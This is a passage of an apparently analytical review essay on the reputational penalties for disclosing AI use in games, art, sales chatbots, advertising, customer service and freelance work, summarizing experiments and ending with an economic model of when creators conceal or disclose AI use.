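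Some reviewers deliberately punished developers for using AI. One called a game close to perfect but refused to recommend it because some of its artwork came from AI. Such protests cannot account for much of the gap, because only 4.7 percent of the reviews of AI games mentioned generative AI. Reviewers who mentioned it recommended the game 49.5 percent of the time, and leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate only from 68.4 to about 69.3 percent. Most of the gap must come from players who disliked AI without saying so, or who thought the games were worse.

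In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for keywords associated with complaints about AI. At least one keyword appeared in 24 percent of the negative reviews of games labeled as using AI and 14 percent of those of unlabeled games. But the keywords included "lazy" and "soulless," which players also use about human work, and the difference on the researchers' main measure could have been due to chance.

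Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that games disclosing AI were received about as well as the rest of the catalog, with a median of 85.9 percent positive reviews. Both have co-founded companies, at least one of which sells AI tools to game developers, but their result is compatible with Burton's. Players who object to AI may see the disclosure and not buy the game, and because they then never review it, the game can lose half its buyers without its rating falling.

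### Artists who learned to avoid the label

If the penalty for an AI label is this large, creators have a strong reason to avoid the label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the art sites DeviantArt and Pixiv require creators to disclose AI use when it plays a significant part in a work, whereas Behance and Flickr only encourage disclosure.

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied a digital art platform that changed its policy twice. The platform first required artists to label AI work, and later began labeling it automatically by reading the metadata of uploaded files, which can record the program that made an image. The researchers used regression discontinuity in time, which compares behavior shortly before and after each change.

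After the first change, fewer artists posted AI work without a label. After the second, evasion rose again, although the platform was now checking more thoroughly. Du and colleagues argue that artists had worked out how the check operated. While the rule was new, artists who broke it could not tell how the platform might find out. Once the platform relied on an automatic metadata check, it caught careless artists, but others could remove the metadata, for instance by uploading a screenshot, and expect to pass.

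The method has no comparison group, so other changes at the same time, such as the release of a better image generator, could have affected the results. Evasion is also hard to count because researchers need their own way to identify unlabeled AI-made works. But the proposed explanation, that a predictable check deters only people who cannot get around it, is not specific to art.

### Why labels make unlabeled work more valuable

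Du and colleagues also found that unlabeled works received more engagement and sales once automatic labeling began. Buyers apparently took a missing label as a sign that a person had made the work, because they expected the platform to have labeled anything made with AI. In Grossman's model, by contrast, buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose a site offers 50 pictures by people and 50 made with AI, and buyers cannot tell them apart. They will pay $100 for a picture they know is by a person and $40 for one they know is made with AI. Without labels, each picture has an even chance of being either, so buyers offer the average, $70. If the site labels 30 of the AI pictures, those sell for $40. Of the 70 unlabeled pictures, 50, or 71 percent, are by people, so buyers offer about $83 for each.

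| AI pictures labeled, out of 50 | Price of an unlabeled picture | Price of a labeled picture | Gain from hiding AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| 30 | $83 | $40 | $43 |
| 45 | $95 | $40 | $55 |

The $40 in the first row is what an artist would get by voluntarily labeling a picture as AI. As the site labels more of the AI pictures, human artists earn more, which is one purpose of the rule. But the few AI pictures that escape the label pass for human work and sell for the same higher price, so the gain from hiding the use of AI also grows.

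Better labeling therefore deters an artist from hiding AI use only if the chance of exposure, or the penalty for it, grows faster than the gain from hiding. Wu and colleagues model that trade-off, likewise assuming that audiences mark down AI work only when it is labeled. The art platform encouraged hiding among artists who knew about the metadata, because it raised the price of unlabeled work and told them how to keep a label off their own.

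Buyers would pay less for unlabeled work if they knew how much of it came from AI. On social media, the share is large. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms including TikTok, Instagram and X, found that 58 percent of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in its sample carried a label or other visible disclosure. The other 42 percent had nothing visible to distinguish them from other unlabeled posts.

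Artists whose AI work is good probably gain the most from hiding that they used AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures have no labels, people tend to believe that a person made the ones they like, whether or not that is true. An attractive AI picture would then benefit from both the missing label and its own appeal, while people could mistake a human artist's picture for AI if they disliked it.

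## Chatbots and AI-written text in sales and customer service

AI-related projects on Kickstarter raised about 40 percent less money once creators had to disclose their use of AI. In an earlier field experiment, the penalty was about twice that size when a sales caller told customers it was a chatbot. Companies that use AI to sell products or handle complaints often lose much less. One reason is that customers who want a refund have to keep talking, whereas they can hang up on an unwanted sales call.

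### Sales calls in 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted loan-renewal sales call from either a person or a chatbot. Some of the chatbots never disclosed that they were chatbots, while others did so before the conversation or later.

Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient salespeople, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

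The sales pitch was equally competent whether or not the chatbot was disclosed, so customers were reacting to the disclosure. Those who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They could also be openly rude, according to the Fox School of Business (2020), where Luo taught.

The loss was smaller among customers with more experience of AI, and when the disclosure came later. A company might therefore prefer to disclose late, since it could say it had been honest and keep more of its sales. But customers who would have refused to talk to a machine would then find out only after talking to one.

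### Newer voice and chat agents

A later experiment found a much smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports that a truck-sharing platform had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11 percent less likely to respond if it said at the start that it was a chatbot. Giving it interjections and filler words made drivers more likely to respond and to say they would accept an order, even when it also made this disclosure.

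The two experiments measured different things, since responding to a call commits a driver to much less than renewing a loan commits a borrower. The drivers already worked with the platform, and the call might bring them a job. The driver study probably predates the current generation of voice agents, so better technology may not explain the smaller penalty.

The best recent evidence on sales comes from text chat. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested an AI sales agent on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Twenty of the sites, including some run by hotels and furniture stores, already had employees answering customers by live chat. Those sites offered some visitors a chat with an employee and others a chat with the agent, which introduced itself as an AI.

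Of visitors who started a chat with the AI, 11.26 percent went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who started one with an employee. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 percent fewer sales with the AI to 6 percent more. Customers rated the AI 4.42 out of 5 and employees 4.43.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, and reports no independent statistical review. Visitors also saw that the agent was an AI before they wrote to it, so those who dislike AI most may never have started a chat. He did not test an agent that hid its identity, so disclosure may still have reduced sales. His results show that an agent that discloses it is an AI can sell about as well as typical staff to people willing to talk to it. Luo and colleagues' chatbot could sell that well only if it did not identify itself first.

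The AI cost 6 cents per conversation and the employees $3.40, so a store could lose many customers and still make more money with the AI. The table applies the losses from the two earlier experiments to 100 conversations, assuming each sale brings in $50 before the cost of the chat.

| Who answers | Sales | Profit after the cost of the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 11.2 | $220 |
| AI, no loss from disclosure | 11.2 | $554 |
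| AI, 11 percent fewer sales | 10.0 | $492 |
| AI, 80 percent fewer sales | 2.2 | $106 |

Disclosure would have to cut sales by about 60 percent before this store earned more with employees than with a chatbot. A smaller loss would not stop the store from using AI, but could tempt it to hide that it does, unless a law required the chatbot to identify itself. If disclosure cut sales by 11 percent, the store would earn $62 more per 100 conversations by concealing the AI.

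Some companies may face a larger loss when they disclose AI on the phone. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, relays a claim that about 4 percent of callers hang up on human agents and nearly 25 percent hang up when told the agent is an AI. The claim comes from an industry interview and deserves less weight than an experiment. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial with 8,000 customers to test whether an AI caller books more appointments if it explains how the customer benefits, such as by getting an earlier date. They have not posted results.

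Disclosure may also fail to protect customers from a voice designed to win their trust. *Digital Lyrebirds* describes experiments with the investment game, in which a player chooses how much money to give a partner, who may return some of it. Participants trusted an AI partner more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice, partly because it seemed similar to them. The researchers found no evidence that disclosing the AI weakened this effect. Gallegos and colleagues likewise found that labeling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

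### AI labels on car reviews

Companies also use AI to write text that customers read before they buy. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a field experiment on a car-selling website in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. They divided 152,634 shoppers into seven groups of roughly 22,000. Six groups saw a summary of customer reviews on each car's page, and the seventh saw none. The researchers varied whether the summary included the car's weaknesses and whether a label attributed it to AI, a human editor, or nobody.

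| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label increased appointments by almost a fifth but cut purchases nearly in half. Because cars on the site cost $62,000 on average, few shoppers bought one, which makes the size of the drop uncertain. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range of a fifth to two thirds.

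Choi and colleagues think the label made the summary more believable because shoppers assumed that AI had worked through a large number of reviews. The strengths then seemed good enough to justify a visit to the dealer, but the weaknesses seemed too serious to risk spending $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation. If it is right, these shoppers were put off because they trusted the AI summary, not because they were averse to AI, and some may have avoided a car they would have regretted buying.

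The explanation works less well for summaries that listed only strengths. If the AI label made those strengths more believable, it should have increased car purchases, but purchases were about the same with the label as without it, and appointments fell.

Whatever the reason, a website that had to label its AI summaries would have more to gain by leaving out the weaknesses. With an AI label, the site sold 87 cars when it left them out and 38 when it included them. Without a label, the figures were 85 and 70.

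### AI labels on advertisements

People who see an AI label on an ad may conclude that the advertiser made little effort. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies by Patil and Rice, published in June 2026, using experiments and data from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. AI disclosures lowered click-through rates, the share of viewers who click, by 2.23 percentage points. Viewers thought less effort had gone into the ad and assumed the product was worse too.

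The loss is hard to judge because MediaCat does not give the click-through rate for ads without a disclosure. The advertiser would lose about a fifth of its clicks if 10 percent of viewers normally clicked, and almost half if 5 percent did.

The penalty was larger for handmade products and smaller when the ad stressed the efficiency of machines. A customer may buy a handmade bowl partly because someone put effort into it, but a customer who wants a parcel delivered by tomorrow has less reason to care about that effort. This could also explain why people accept AI more readily in services where speed matters most.

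*Made with AI* also finds that perceived effort matters. It combines data from TikTok with six preregistered experiments, and finds that AI labels reduced engagement because viewers felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have put in less work. Viewers did not think the content was worse. Labels that signaled more effort did less damage. In a small set of interviews that MediaCat also describes, young adults likewise trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than ads described as fully AI-generated.

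*The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels hurt opinions of an ad more when they appeared before it or used stronger language about automation. Customers in Luo and colleagues' study also reacted most strongly when the disclosure came early.

Not every test finds a penalty. The research firm MediaScience showed 900 Americans video ads with four kinds of AI disclosure and found no loss on the main measures of ad performance, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. MediaScience ran the study with an AI video platform, which would benefit from that result. Measures such as recall can also stay the same while clicks fall, because a viewer may remember an ad and still not want the product.

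Advertisers have another reason not to label AI-made ads. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely by AI attracted more clicks than ads made by human experts, whether or not AI had modified the human ads. If AI-made ads get more clicks and labels reduce them, advertisers earn the most from AI-made ads that people don't recognize as AI-made.

### Three complaints about service chatbots

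A customer who says she hates service chatbots may mean that she would rather talk to a person even if the chatbot were just as good, that chatbots give worse answers, or that they keep her from reaching someone who could solve her problem. Surveys often merge these complaints, although companies would have to respond to them differently. A better chatbot would address the bad answers, and a button that calls an employee would address the lack of access, but neither would satisfy someone who objects to AI as such.

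The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Eighty-seven percent said that access to a human agent is essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. Customers who said this may still accept AI for some tasks. Someone can be happy to ask a chatbot about opening hours and still want a person available when a payment goes missing.

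In the same survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. This suggests that general dislike of AI is not the main problem. Customers may have trusted the outside tool to work better or to serve their interests.

A bad experience seems to put most customers off chatbots, since only 27 percent told Gartner they would try one again afterward. Gartner also found that 49 percent would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7 percent had used one in their latest interaction. Gartner's analyst blames the gap on past failures, though part of it may be because many companies offered no chatbot.

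Experiments can separate the complaints more clearly. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) gave participants a financial incentive to choose well between ways of getting help, and found that they used a chatbot more when it performed better. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, another version of the study, reports that participants still used the chatbot less than they would have if saving time had been their only goal.

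Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and solves the problem for 60 percent of customers, and the other 40 percent then wait 5 minutes for an employee. Starting with the chatbot takes 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 minutes on average, while going straight to an employee takes 5. A customer who cared only about average time would start with the chatbot.

Many participants avoided choices like this because they disliked going through an imperfect first stage that might only pass them on to an expert, which the researchers call gatekeeper aversion. Distrust of algorithms could strengthen this aversion, but a person who answers the phone and cannot help is also a gatekeeper. Some of the anger at AI in customer service is therefore an objection to putting a gatekeeper between customers and experts, which companies did long before they had chatbots.

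People may still object more to a machine when it turns them down. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) argues that customers with complex problems find a machine's answer hollow even when the chatbot is capable. But a customer who has lost a dispute over a bank fee has an obvious reason to ask for someone else, and might do the same if an employee had refused her.

### Klarna's partial return to human agents

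Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the best-known example of a company appearing to abandon AI customer service. In early 2024 it introduced a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology, and later that year it said AI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It also stopped hiring for more than a year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had paid too much attention to cost. "What you end up having is lower quality," he told Bloomberg, in an interview reprinted in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and said this was critical for the brand.

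The change was smaller than it sounded. Klarna began with two new remote agents and hoped that this group would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents it already had. It did not plan to replace the chatbot. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company would still not replace most employees who left. March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski was clarifying his remarks less than two weeks after the interview appeared.

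By November 2025, Klarna said its AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The company was still promoting the chatbot in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) gave the number of agents as 800.

Siemiatkowski's explanation was that cost-cutting had led to poor quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the chatbot could not handle complicated questions. Klarna, however, reported no drop in satisfaction after introducing the chatbot, and said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Both accounts may be true if most customers had simple questions and a minority had very bad experiences.

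There is little sign that customers left. In the third quarter of 2025 Klarna had 114 million active users, 32 percent more than a year earlier. Its spending on customer service and operations rose 19 percent, from $42 million to $50 million, so it spent less per user. A year later, purchases through Klarna were up 24 percent in the United States and 7 percent elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026).

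Klarna most likely promised a human option because of complaints and fear for its brand, and kept the AI because it lowered costs. No single public error seems to have forced the decision. Investors may also have influenced it, since Klarna was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and Leggett wondered how far the company had managed its cost savings to look good for the sale. If a reputational penalty did affect Klarna, it gave customers a way around the chatbot but did not make the company use less AI.

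Growth in Klarna's users is weak evidence that its existing customers were happy. Klarna works with more than 600,000 retailers, and a shopper who sees it at the checkout may know nothing about its customer service. A customer who does know about it may still have installments left to pay, and must deal with Klarna until she has paid them, even if she never uses it for another purchase.

### When customers cannot easily leave

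In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers stay honest because dissatisfied customers take their business elsewhere. But changing companies often involves switching costs, which include any fees, lost discounts, paperwork and time.

Suppose a bank's chatbot costs a customer $30 a year in wasted time and frustration, and she would otherwise stay with the bank for four more years. Moving her account would take a day of paperwork that she values at $150. She leaves only if

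d × T > s,

where d is the yearly harm she would avoid by moving, T is the number of years, and s is the switching cost. Here the harm comes to $120, so she stays. She may tell the bank and all her friends that the chatbot is dreadful, but the bank keeps her money.

The bank can therefore do her up to $150 of harm without losing her as a customer. If the other bank also uses a poor chatbot, she gains even less by switching. If the difference between the two chatbots is worth only $5 a year to her, she would stay unless she could switch for less than $20. A partisan voter without an acceptable alternative is in a similar position.

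Switching costs also help explain why the same technology can face a large penalty in sales and a small one in service. Customers in Luo and colleagues' study could turn down the chatbot's offer by hanging up. A passenger who needs an airline to rebook a canceled flight has already paid for the ticket and cannot take the problem to another airline.

New customers are freer to choose, so a company that wants to grow still has reason to care what people say about its service. But the chatbot's reputation can affect their choice only if they hear about it before they sign up, and few people check how a bank handles complaints when comparing interest rates.

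Customers can also penalize a company without leaving it, by refusing to use its chatbot and asking for a person. At the costs Tannenbaum reports, each such request replaces a 6-cent conversation with a $3.40 one. A company with a poor chatbot would then lose much of the saving that led it to use AI, even if every customer stayed. It can avoid this cost by making its employees hard to reach, and customers who can't easily switch to another company can do little about it.

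## Admitting AI use compared with being caught

Experiments have found that people lose trust by admitting they used AI, and lose more if someone else reveals it. They may still do better by saying nothing, because exposure is often unlikely. Losing trust can matter more to a freelancer or job applicant than to a bank. A bank can usually keep customers who dislike its chatbot, while a freelancer or applicant may depend on the good opinion of one person who can easily choose someone else.

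### Thirteen experiments on trust

The main evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants judged professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, artists and investment funds, whose tasks ranged from writing messages to analyzing data and making art. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not.

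*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports the size of three of these losses. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Readers in Raj and colleagues' study rated stories only about 6 percent lower. These percentages come from different scales and are only roughly comparable, but people may also forgive AI use more readily in a story than in a person they have to rely on.

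Schilke and Reimann tried to soften the effect by changing the wording. Some disclosures said that AI had only proofread the work, and others that a person had reviewed what the AI produced. Trust still fell, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. Altay and Gilardi's participants forgave light polishing, but they were judging whether a headline was true, which polishing hardly affects. Someone deciding whether to trust a colleague may take even AI proofreading as a sign of how that colleague works.

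Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Even people who often used AI themselves trusted others less for using it. All this evidence comes from a few wealthy countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) points out that the disclosure experiments it reviews, including these 13, used American, Dutch and British samples.

### Why admission costs trust

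Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to lower perceived legitimacy: people who use AI seem to be doing their job improperly. For example, students may expect a professor to read their exams and feel let down if a machine does it, even if the grades are accurate.

According to Glessmer's (2025) summary of the paper, two comparisons support this explanation. Students trusted a professor who used a teaching assistant for grading more than one who used AI, so delegation alone cannot explain the loss of trust. Participants also trusted an AI system that did a task alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. If they had doubted only the AI's accuracy, a person's involvement should have increased their trust.

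In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six found this inappropriate. When asked why, they called it unusual, lazy or insincere, and one wrote, "She's outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology." The other 54 had no such concerns.

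The researchers then showed 94 people a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed an employee. Average trust in the director was 2.81 when AI was not mentioned and 2.38 when participants learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, a loss of about 15 percent (Cohen's d of 0.46). Participants also thought the director less committed and less authentic. The researchers did not vary these impressions separately, so they could not establish which one caused the loss of trust. People may also expect more personal care in a dismissal letter than in most business writing.

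### When honesty is the worse bet

Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. As with the company that saved $1,000 on a brochure, that depends on the chance of exposure. If admission costs D, exposure costs E and the chance of exposure is p, honesty costs less on average only if

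p > D/E.

Suppose a designer would lose 20 percent of a client's trust by admitting she used AI, as in the experiment, and 40 percent if she hid it and was exposed. Admitting it would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were above one half. Even if exposure would destroy the client's trust completely, the chance would still have to be above one in five.

Exposure can lose her more than this client's trust, however. The client might demand a refund or warn other clients. King Features and Ars Technica stopped employing writers whose AI use came to light. The risk also accumulates with each job. If each job carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 20 jobs for the same client is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Concealment is therefore riskier for someone who wants a long relationship with a client than for someone making a single sale.

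Silence also helps her only if the client assumes she did the work herself. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people tend to assume this. In November 2024 they had 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and skill, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score where zero is about average.

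| What participants were told | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI may have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | –0.94 |

Participants who were told nothing thought as well of Alex as those who were told that Alex had written every word. Even those reminded of AI gave Alex most of the benefit of the doubt. They put the chance of AI authorship at just under 20 percent, if they averaged the impressions people formed when told that Alex or AI had done the writing, weighted by how likely they thought each case was. Yet 46 percent of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

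These readers assumed the best, unlike the buyers in Grossman's model, who assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. Readers may have become more suspicious since 2024.

### Paying to punish AI users

Participants in these studies could express distrust without giving anything up. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would spend money to punish someone for using AI. The researchers first paid 143 people in Britain to count emojis in five grids, with a 20 pence bonus for each correct answer. Most of them could press a button to see a language model's answer, which the researchers had already confirmed was correct.

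A representative sample of 491 British adults then made decisions about people who had earned the full £1 bonus. Each decision maker had 40 tokens, worth a penny each, and could keep them or spend them to destroy the other person's bonus. Every token spent destroyed five pence, so 20 tokens wiped out the whole bonus, and nobody gained from the destruction. Each participant made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random.

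In some cases the decision makers saw how often the person had actually used the AI, and in others they saw only what the person had reported.

| Tasks done with AI, out of 5 | Bonus destroyed, actual use shown | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, participants destroyed about 36 percent of the bonus of people who had used AI for every task. But they also destroyed about 10 percent when the person had never had access to AI, so only about 26 percentage points are a response to AI use. Participants also varied widely, and at least half destroyed 20 percent or less.

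Punishment was also cheap. Destroying 36 pence cost the punisher about 7 pence, and because only one decision in 13 counted, the expected cost was about half a penny. The experiment shows that many people will give up a little money to punish AI use, but it doesn't show that they would give up a product they wanted.

People who said they had used no AI lost slightly more than people whose records showed they had used none. Niszczota and Grützner think the decision makers suspected some of the first group of lying. The advertising employee in Carnevale's experiment also gained nothing by saying he avoided AI. But this suspicion was far too weak to discourage lying. Someone who had used AI for every task lost about 32 pence by admitting it, but would have lost less than 12 pence by claiming to have used none.

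The experiment did not let people stay silent about using AI, which is how most people outside a laboratory would conceal it. An explicit denial may also have looked more suspicious than usual because it was shown among a series of admissions.

### What a counting task can show

The decision makers' most likely motive was a belief that people who had AI do the work had not earned their money. They were not punishing bad work, because everyone whose bonus was at risk had given five correct answers, and no one had broken a rule, because the researchers had provided the button. Decision makers rated heavy users as lazier and less competent, and those who gave the harshest ratings tended to destroy more of the bonus money.

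Most audiences care about more than effort. A client who commissions a logo can use it and may not mind how long it took to make, whereas nobody in the experiment had any use for an emoji count.

The game also differs from a market because participants had to pay to punish AI use, whereas a customer who refuses to buy an AI-made book keeps their money. The game may therefore understate how readily people penalize AI use. However, participants received tokens that they could spend only on destruction and saw 13 cases that differed only in AI use, so some may have felt that the researchers expected them to punish it. This is less of a concern because the results were similar when the researchers analyzed only the first set of cases that each participant saw.

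The finding that punishment rises steadily with the amount of AI used is easier to generalize, since Kickstarter backers showed a similar pattern. But rising penalties can discourage heavy use only where the audience can see how much was used.

### Freelancers whose AI use was visible

The prospect of a penalty can change how people work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who received a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

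All the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they were likely to be next time. Even so, workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others. They were also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong record on Upwork did not remove the effect.

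They had reason to worry. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another and paid them according to the accuracy of their matched partner. The raters still marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. Fear of a reputational penalty restrained AI use here without any rule against it, but the use it discouraged was harmless and improved the work.

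### How freelancers decide what to tell clients

Most freelancers can avoid this scrutiny because their clients see only the finished work. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 others and 145 clients. About 79 percent of the freelancers used AI. Among those interviewed, 39 percent disclosed their AI use only if a client asked, and 12 percent disclosed it without being asked. Another 22 percent disclosed it with reassurances, for example that they had made the final decisions themselves. For 20 percent, disclosure depended on the project, and 7 percent never disclosed their use.

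In the surveys, 26 percent of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9 percent of freelancers said they would. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found a similar gap among 727 people, who thought disclosure more necessary when they took the reader's perspective than when they took the writer's.

Many freelancers did not see their silence as concealment. Nearly two thirds believed that clients could recognize AI use most of the time, and one took a client's failure to mention it as "a silent 'yes.'" Clients were much less confident, rating their own ability to recognize AI only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. The freelance platforms provided no detection tools. Freelancers who overestimate a client's ability to detect AI may therefore be less likely to disclose it, because they think the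 client already knows. This is the opposite of the formula above, in which a higher chance of exposure makes people more honest.

Others reasoned much as the designer did. They knew that a client could end the contract or demand a refund, but thought they were unlikely to meet one who objected strongly. They also feared losing work to faster or cheaper competitors if they did not use AI. None described a conflict with a client over AI, which suggests that clients rarely found out or that few minded. But these people were willing to discuss their AI use with researchers, and those with more to hide may not have taken part.

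Clients' rules could make freelancers less likely to disclose AI use. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 more freelancers the AI policies that clients had written. When a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure would only prove misconduct. Freelancers were more willing to disclose when a policy encouraged AI, although many of the clients who wrote such policies thought disclosure unnecessary.

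Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) described disclosure in academic publishing as an honor system, because editors and reviewers cannot check what authors report. Several authors preferred vague disclosures because they worried about how readers would react. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found that some people hesitated to disclose AI use even in work they were proud of, because they feared others would assume that AI had done everything. The sample was small and mostly heavy AI users, who might worry less about this than most people.

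### Whether the penalty depends on race or gender

If some groups lose more by admitting AI use, a disclosure rule would burden them more. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens by race and gender, in a preregistered experiment with 1,970 people. Everyone read the same human-written news article about health. The researchers used different photos and biographies to vary the author's apparent race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (man, woman or non-binary). Half of the 18 versions included a notice that AI tools had assisted with the article.

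The notice lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers found no significant difference in the penalty by race or gender. But each version had only about 110 readers, and barely half of all participants correctly recalled the author's race and gender and whether there was an AI notice. With a penalty this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

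Cheong and colleagues also had two AI models rate the article, since some employers and schools now use AI to evaluate writing. Both models gave lower ratings when the notice appeared, by 0.11 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike the human readers, the models also gave different ratings depending on the author's race or gender. Without the notice, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points above men. These gaps largely disappeared when the notice was present, so disclosure lowered ratings most for the authors each model had rated higher. Both models were small even then and are now well out of date, so current systems may behave differently.

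The experiment measured what happens after an author discloses AI use, so it could not show whom people suspect of using it. Groups that attract more suspicion, as authors of color reportedly did in the French book trade, could lose more even if the penalty is the same for everyone.

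## A model of who hides AI use when detection is imperfect

The thousands of creators on a platform will not all make the same choice about AI, because some have audiences that hardly mind it and others have audiences that hate it. Wu and colleagues modeled how such creators divide into those who avoid AI, those who use it and say so, and those who use it and hide it.

### Three choices for each creator

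Every creator in the model makes one work, such as a video or a picture, and better works earn more. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue as commission. Making the work by hand costs the creator c, while using AI costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. A handmade work has quality 1, and an AI-made work has quality v, which may be lower or higher than 1.

The platform requires creators to disclose AI use. When a creator does, the audience values the work at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction measures the audience's acceptance of AI and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. It might be 0.1 for a poet and 0.9 for someone who makes spreadsheet tutorials.

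A creator who conceals AI use faces a detector with accuracy β. If the detector misses the work, the audience pays for its full quality, v. If the detector catches it, the audience applies the usual discount f and a second discount, k, for the concealment, and the platform imposes a fine, p. The creator's average profit from each choice is therefore:

- No AI: (1 − r) − c
- AI, concealed: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
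- AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc

Setting the first two equal gives the acceptance level at which a creator is indifferent between avoiding AI and concealing it:

f₁ = [(1 − r)(1 − (1 − β)v + βp) − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)βkv]

Setting the last two equal gives the level at which a creator is indifferent between concealing and disclosing:

f₂ = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − βk)v]

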